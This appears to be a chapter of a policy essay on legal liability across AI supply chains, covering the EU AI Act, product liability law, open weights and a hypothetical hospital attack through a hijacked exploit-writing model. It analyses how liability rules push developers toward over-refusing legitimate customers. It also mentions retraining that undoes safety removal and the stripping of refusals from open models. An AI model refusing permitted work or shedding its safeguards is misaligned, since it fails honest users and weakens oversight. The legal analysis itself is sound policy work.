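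*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) argues that AI services have made the problem worse by spreading it across companies. One company trains a model, another runs the servers, a third builds the model into a product and a fourth uses the product. Each can usually see only the companies it deals with directly, and perhaps one step further. The paper calls this limit the accountability horizon. A developer may approve a security vendor for exploit-writing without knowing the vendor's clients, and the clients may not know which model the vendor uses. A risk assessment needs to cover both how the model was made and how people use it, and often no single company knows both.

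One proposal is to assign duties according to who actually has control, whatever the contracts say. European data protection law already works partly this way. The EU's highest court has held that several companies can each be responsible for the parts of the data processing they influence, even if they never had access to the personal data. AI companies, by contrast, often reserve the right in their service agreements to change or withdraw the service while disclaiming liability for what happens through it. Under the proposal, a developer that can revoke a tester's access at its sole discretion would have to answer for how it uses that power.

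In 2023, Cobbe and colleagues observed that AI services made few if any checks on their customers, and suggested borrowing the "know your customer" rules that banks follow. Trusted access programmes now do much of this. But if responsibility depends on each party's contribution, knowledge and control, a developer has more to answer for with each check, because it gains knowledge and control, while a developer that checks nobody could plead ignorance. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) would avoid this by also considering each party's capacity to prevent harm, so that a developer that could easily have checked its customers would answer for not doing so.

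The developer is also made up of many people. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models agree to say in advance who does what about serious risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The company must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. For a capability switch, one named executive could own the decision to restore a model's virology capabilities, and someone else could check it.

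### How far European law follows control

Article 25 of the EU's AI Act can shift responsibility for an AI system to a company that changes it. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and so takes on the main legal duties, if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or repurposes another AI system for a high-risk use.

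Cobbe and colleagues criticised an early draft for making customers responsible for things only the developer controls, such as how it trained the model. They warned that customers who could never meet these duties might pretend to. The amended text partly addresses this by requiring the original provider to supply documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider access for testing. But the original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one. A developer can therefore avoid these duties by adding a sentence to its terms, which is the kind of contractual exemption Cobbe and colleagues wanted to prevent.

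Article 25 may rarely apply to restored capabilities. The high-risk category covers uses such as recruitment and medical devices, and a hospital that tests its own patches does not obviously belong there. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a Brussels research centre whose members include Apple and Microsoft, adds that identifying a substantial modification requires an earlier assessment to compare the changed system with, which general-purpose systems usually lack.

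Risk can also increase without anyone making a substantial modification. CERRE imagines a hospital where one AI system rates patients' surgical risk and another uses those ratings to set its alarms. The supplier of the first system improves it with a planned update that changes what a "high" rating means. The alarms then become less reliable, even though nobody has changed the second system. A developer that restores a capability in a model could affect products built on that model in the same way.

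The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a separate rule for people who modify these models, based on how much computing the modification uses. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a modifier becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that trained the original model, and then mainly has to document their own changes. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, according to the law firm Freshfields. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

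That threshold is far too high to cover someone who restores a dangerous capability. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. Retraining a model with 100 billion parameters on 300 million tokens, the amount used against the filtered biology models described earlier, would take about

6 × 10¹¹ × (3 × 10⁸) = 1.8 × 10²⁰ operations

which is some 18,000 times less than the threshold. Thorough removal can cost much more. At its strongest, the unlearning method UNDO took well over a third of the computing of a full training run. A company that used it on someone else's model could become a provider by making the model safer, while a company that undid the work with a little retraining would not.

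The EU is phasing in the Cyber Resilience Act, which puts duties on whoever assembles a product. Article 13(5) of the Act, formally *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), requires manufacturers to exercise due diligence over components they take from others, including free software that nobody sells. A vendor that builds a restricted model into a security product therefore can't leave all the checking to the model's developer. But the duty is to make sure that components don't compromise the product's own security, so a product could meet it and still be very good at attacking other people's systems.

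A third law, the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024), governs compensation. It treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Under Article 8(2), anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially counts as its manufacturer. A product is still within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorised the change or can still update the product. A developer that restores a model's ability to write exploits on its own servers therefore remains the manufacturer, regardless of how many bodies helped approve the customer.

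The directive imposes a form of strict liability, so an injured person has to prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that anyone was careless. Some have already argued for strict liability for algorithmic systems because of the problem of many hands, according to a review in the legal journal Jotwell. Britain may follow the EU. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) reports that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, proposed in October to bring software and AI under the UK's strict liability regime. Its final report is due in late 2027. The directive's rules may not start at the same time across the EU, since Ireland had published no draft law five days before the deadline, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

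### Should the harness builder have to assess the system?

Riegler and colleagues argue that these laws do not clearly account for the party that builds the harness. In their own experiment, a model in a harness found flaws that it could not find alone. The AgentFlow project went much further, using an automated search for better harnesses, with an open-weight model, to find ten previously unknown flaws in a real web browser. The model's developer could hardly have tested for that, because the harness did not exist when it released the model. Riegler and colleagues conclude that whoever assembles such a system should have the duty to assess what it can do, since the assembler controls the system and can best foresee its behaviour.

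The proposed duty is narrow. It would apply to evaluators, companies that build models into products, and others who publish or rely on capability figures. The proposal leaves regulators to decide who pays when a harness causes harm, and it acknowledges that criminals would ignore the duty.

Existing roles may already cover the harness builder. Anyone who puts an AI system into service can be its provider, and Article 25 deals with people who modify other people's systems. Riegler and colleagues reply that companies often build a harness for internal tests and never put it on the market, so the provider's duties may never begin. They add that Article 25's rule on substantial modification applies only to existing high-risk systems, and an open-weight general model may not be one. Companies that build on general-purpose models have some duties, but these are mostly about information and don't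 require tests of offensive skill. The one-third guideline doesn't cover harness builders either, because building a harness uses no training compute.

Riegler and colleagues' argument about internal use is their weakest, because the AI Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use. This makes little practical difference, though, since most of a provider's duties apply only if the system is high-risk. A vendor that sells a product with a powerful harness faces more legal risk from the Product Liability Directive, but only after someone is hurt. Riegler and colleagues are still right that there is a gap, because no European rule clearly requires either the vendor or an organization that builds a system for its own use to find out beforehand how well the assembled system can attack.

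The whole duty should not move to the harness builder. A hospital's two testers may write a simple harness in an afternoon, and they have neither the time nor the skill to measure everything it could do. The duty makes more sense for a company that sells a harness or publishes results from one. The developer would still be responsible for telling that company what the model could do in earlier tests.

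### After the weights are public

It is harder to tell who controls a model when anyone can download it. Dries Buytaert, founder of the website software Drupal, argues in *Responsibility follows control* (2026), on his blog dri.es, that open weights divide control among several parties. The developer controls training, testing and the decision to publish. A repository such as Hugging Face controls what it says about a model's origin and which files it checks. A product builder controls the data and tools the model can use, and users answer for deliberate misuse. Buytaert compares this to drunk driving, where governments regulate cars, drivers and bars separately. Many US states hold a bar liable if it serves a visibly drunk customer who then hurts someone.

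The control principle, if applied strictly, favours developers that give up control. OpenAI can monitor its customers and close their accounts, so it has to answer for failing to do so. Z.ai can do neither to someone who has downloaded GLM‑5.3. The European Union's liability directive has a similar effect, because courts consider how safe a product was when it left the manufacturer's control. A downloaded model leaves that control on the day of release, while a hosted model remains under it for as long as the developer can update it.

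Publishing a model's weights is better understood as the developer's last exercise of control over it. Riegler and colleagues therefore want developers of open-weight models to do elicitation testing before release. The EU's code of practice takes a similar approach. According to Özcan and colleagues, it recognises that these models are hard to monitor and emphasises safeguards, documentation and warnings before release. They also point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

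EU law is tougher on the developers of the biggest open models than on the people who alter those models. The European Commission says open-source developers lose their exemptions once their model poses systemic risk. But the liability directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that removes a model's refusals and sells the result could count as a manufacturer, while a hobbyist who posts the same files for free probably would not, even if thousands of people downloaded them.

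### Government orders and refusals

An official who orders a capability withdrawn is rarely liable for the resulting harm. Suppose an authority orders a developer to remove toxicology from a model, and the model then gives a doctor a dangerously incomplete answer about a poisoning. Under Article 11 of the European Union's Product Liability Directive, the developer escapes liability if it proves that the defect came from complying with legal requirements. The patient can't bring a product claim against the authority either, because the authority did not make or sell the model. The patient would have to rely on national law about wrongful acts by the state.

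Compensation is not much easier to get under American law. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the federal government for negligence but excludes officials' discretionary decisions, and the June export order would very likely count as one. Customers of Fable 5 who lost business that month could ask a court to lift the order, as Legion LegalTech did, but they had little chance of recovering their losses.

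Cobbe and colleagues define accountability as a relationship in which someone explains their conduct to a body that can impose consequences. The congressional hearing on the June order met only the first half of this definition. Jeffrey Kessler had to explain the order to members of the House, but the committee could not reverse it or compensate anyone. If orders expired and the Secretary had to justify them on request, as in the FRONTIER Act, a court would at least have something definite to review.

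Developers also face little legal risk from a wrong refusal. A company usually has no legal duty to sell to a particular customer. Under the liability directive, a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists, so a hospital couldn't call Fable defective just because Mythos would have helped where Fable refused. The directive does require courts to consider whether a product meant to prevent damage has failed to do so. That might help a customer whose defensive tool stopped answering during an attack, but not an applicant who never got the tool.

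Proving that a refusal led to harm is another obstacle. Suppose ten hospitals are refused a capability and all ten are later attacked. Access would have prevented three of the attacks, but nobody can tell which three. Each hospital can show only a 30% chance that access would have prevented the attack on it, so all ten would lose in court under the usual civil standard of "more likely than not", even though three of them would have been protected if they had been given access.

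This imbalance encourages developers to refuse too much. In the earlier example, a company should refuse any request with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. If liability doubles the cost of harmful answers but not of wrong refusals, that threshold falls to about 0.5%, and the company turns away more honest applicants. A fixed penalty for missing a decision deadline or giving no reasons would raise the cost of careless refusals without requiring anyone to prove what would have happened otherwise.

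### A stolen login and a hospital

Suppose that in 2027 a six-person security firm in an EU country is allowed to use a new hosted model to write exploits. A licensed vetting body approved the firm after the firm ticked a box saying that all its logins resisted phishing. The regulator's rules let the vetting body accept this claim without checking it, but one old account had no protection against phishing.

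On a Friday evening a thief steals that account's password. By 1 a.m. on Saturday the account has sent 4,000 requests, against about 150 on a normal day, and the developer's monitor flags it, but nobody reviews alerts at weekends. At 11 p.m., 22 hours after the alert, the thief breaks into a hospital through a flaw whose patch came out nine days earlier. The emergency department closes. An ambulance has to take a stroke patient to another city, and the patient suffers lasting injury worth €300,000 in damages. The hospital loses €4 million.

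The thief is most to blame, but the police may never find out who it was. How much blame the others deserve depends on which principle is used to judge them.

| | Control | Foreseeability | Strict product liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Most responsible: it could have suspended the account for 22 hours | Very responsible once its monitor had flagged the account | Pays the patient, if the service was defective |
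| Vetting body | Little: its decision was months old | A lot: it knew it had not checked the claim | Nothing |
| Security firm | Some: it was in charge of the login | A lot: it had promised protection that it did not have | Nothing to the patient |
| Regulator | Little: it could have changed the rule but not stopped the attack | Some: it allowed unchecked claims | Nothing |

The two principles differ most when applied to the vetting body. If responsibility follows control at the time of the attack, the body can approve applicants carelessly and no longer be responsible a few months later. Foreseeability gives a fairer result, because anyone who vets users of a hacking tool should expect thieves to want those users' accounts. The law could also bring the results closer together by requiring the vetting body to recheck its approvals and giving it the power to suspend them.

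Strict liability would probably be quickest for the patient. She would argue that a service able to write exploits is defective if it lets an obvious hijacking run for 22 hours. The developer would answer that the model did what it was supposed to do for an approved account. Under the European Union's directive, a court could order the developer to hand over its alert records, and would presume a defect if the developer refused. If she won, the developer could not reduce its payment by blaming the thief, the firm's weak login or the hospital's missing patch. In America, the draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for a model's unintended actions, but it might do little for a similar patient because the model's user intended the attack.

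The hospital could not use the directive, because only natural persons can claim and the rules exclude professional property and data. It would have to prove fault under national law. The EU had planned a separate AI Liability Directive to fill such gaps, but the Commission withdrew the proposal in late 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*).

That exclusion affects how careful the developer will be. Suppose weekend reviewers cost €500,000 a year and would prevent one such attack every five years. The attack's full cost of €4.3 million averages €860,000 a year, so society would gain from hiring them. But if the developer expects to pay only the patient, hiring them would save it only €60,000 a year, so it has no financial reason to do so.

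A court hearing the hospital's claim would also have to decide whether the restored capability made any difference. If the developer showed that the thief could have written the same exploit with GLM‑5.3, the developer's share of the blame should fall. Restoring that capability should therefore carry less liability as open models catch up. The defence would fail if the logs showed that the thief relied on skills no open model had.

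If it did fail, a reasonable division of the hospital's €4 million might be 60% to the developer, which had the clearest chance to stop the attack, and 10% each to the security firm and the vetting body. The hospital would bear the other 20% for leaving a known flaw open for nine days. A six-person firm might struggle to pay its €400,000, so the licence should have required it to carry insurance. The regulator would pay nothing, but it should have to explain publicly why it accepted a ticked box as proof, and check how many other approved firms had ticked the same box.
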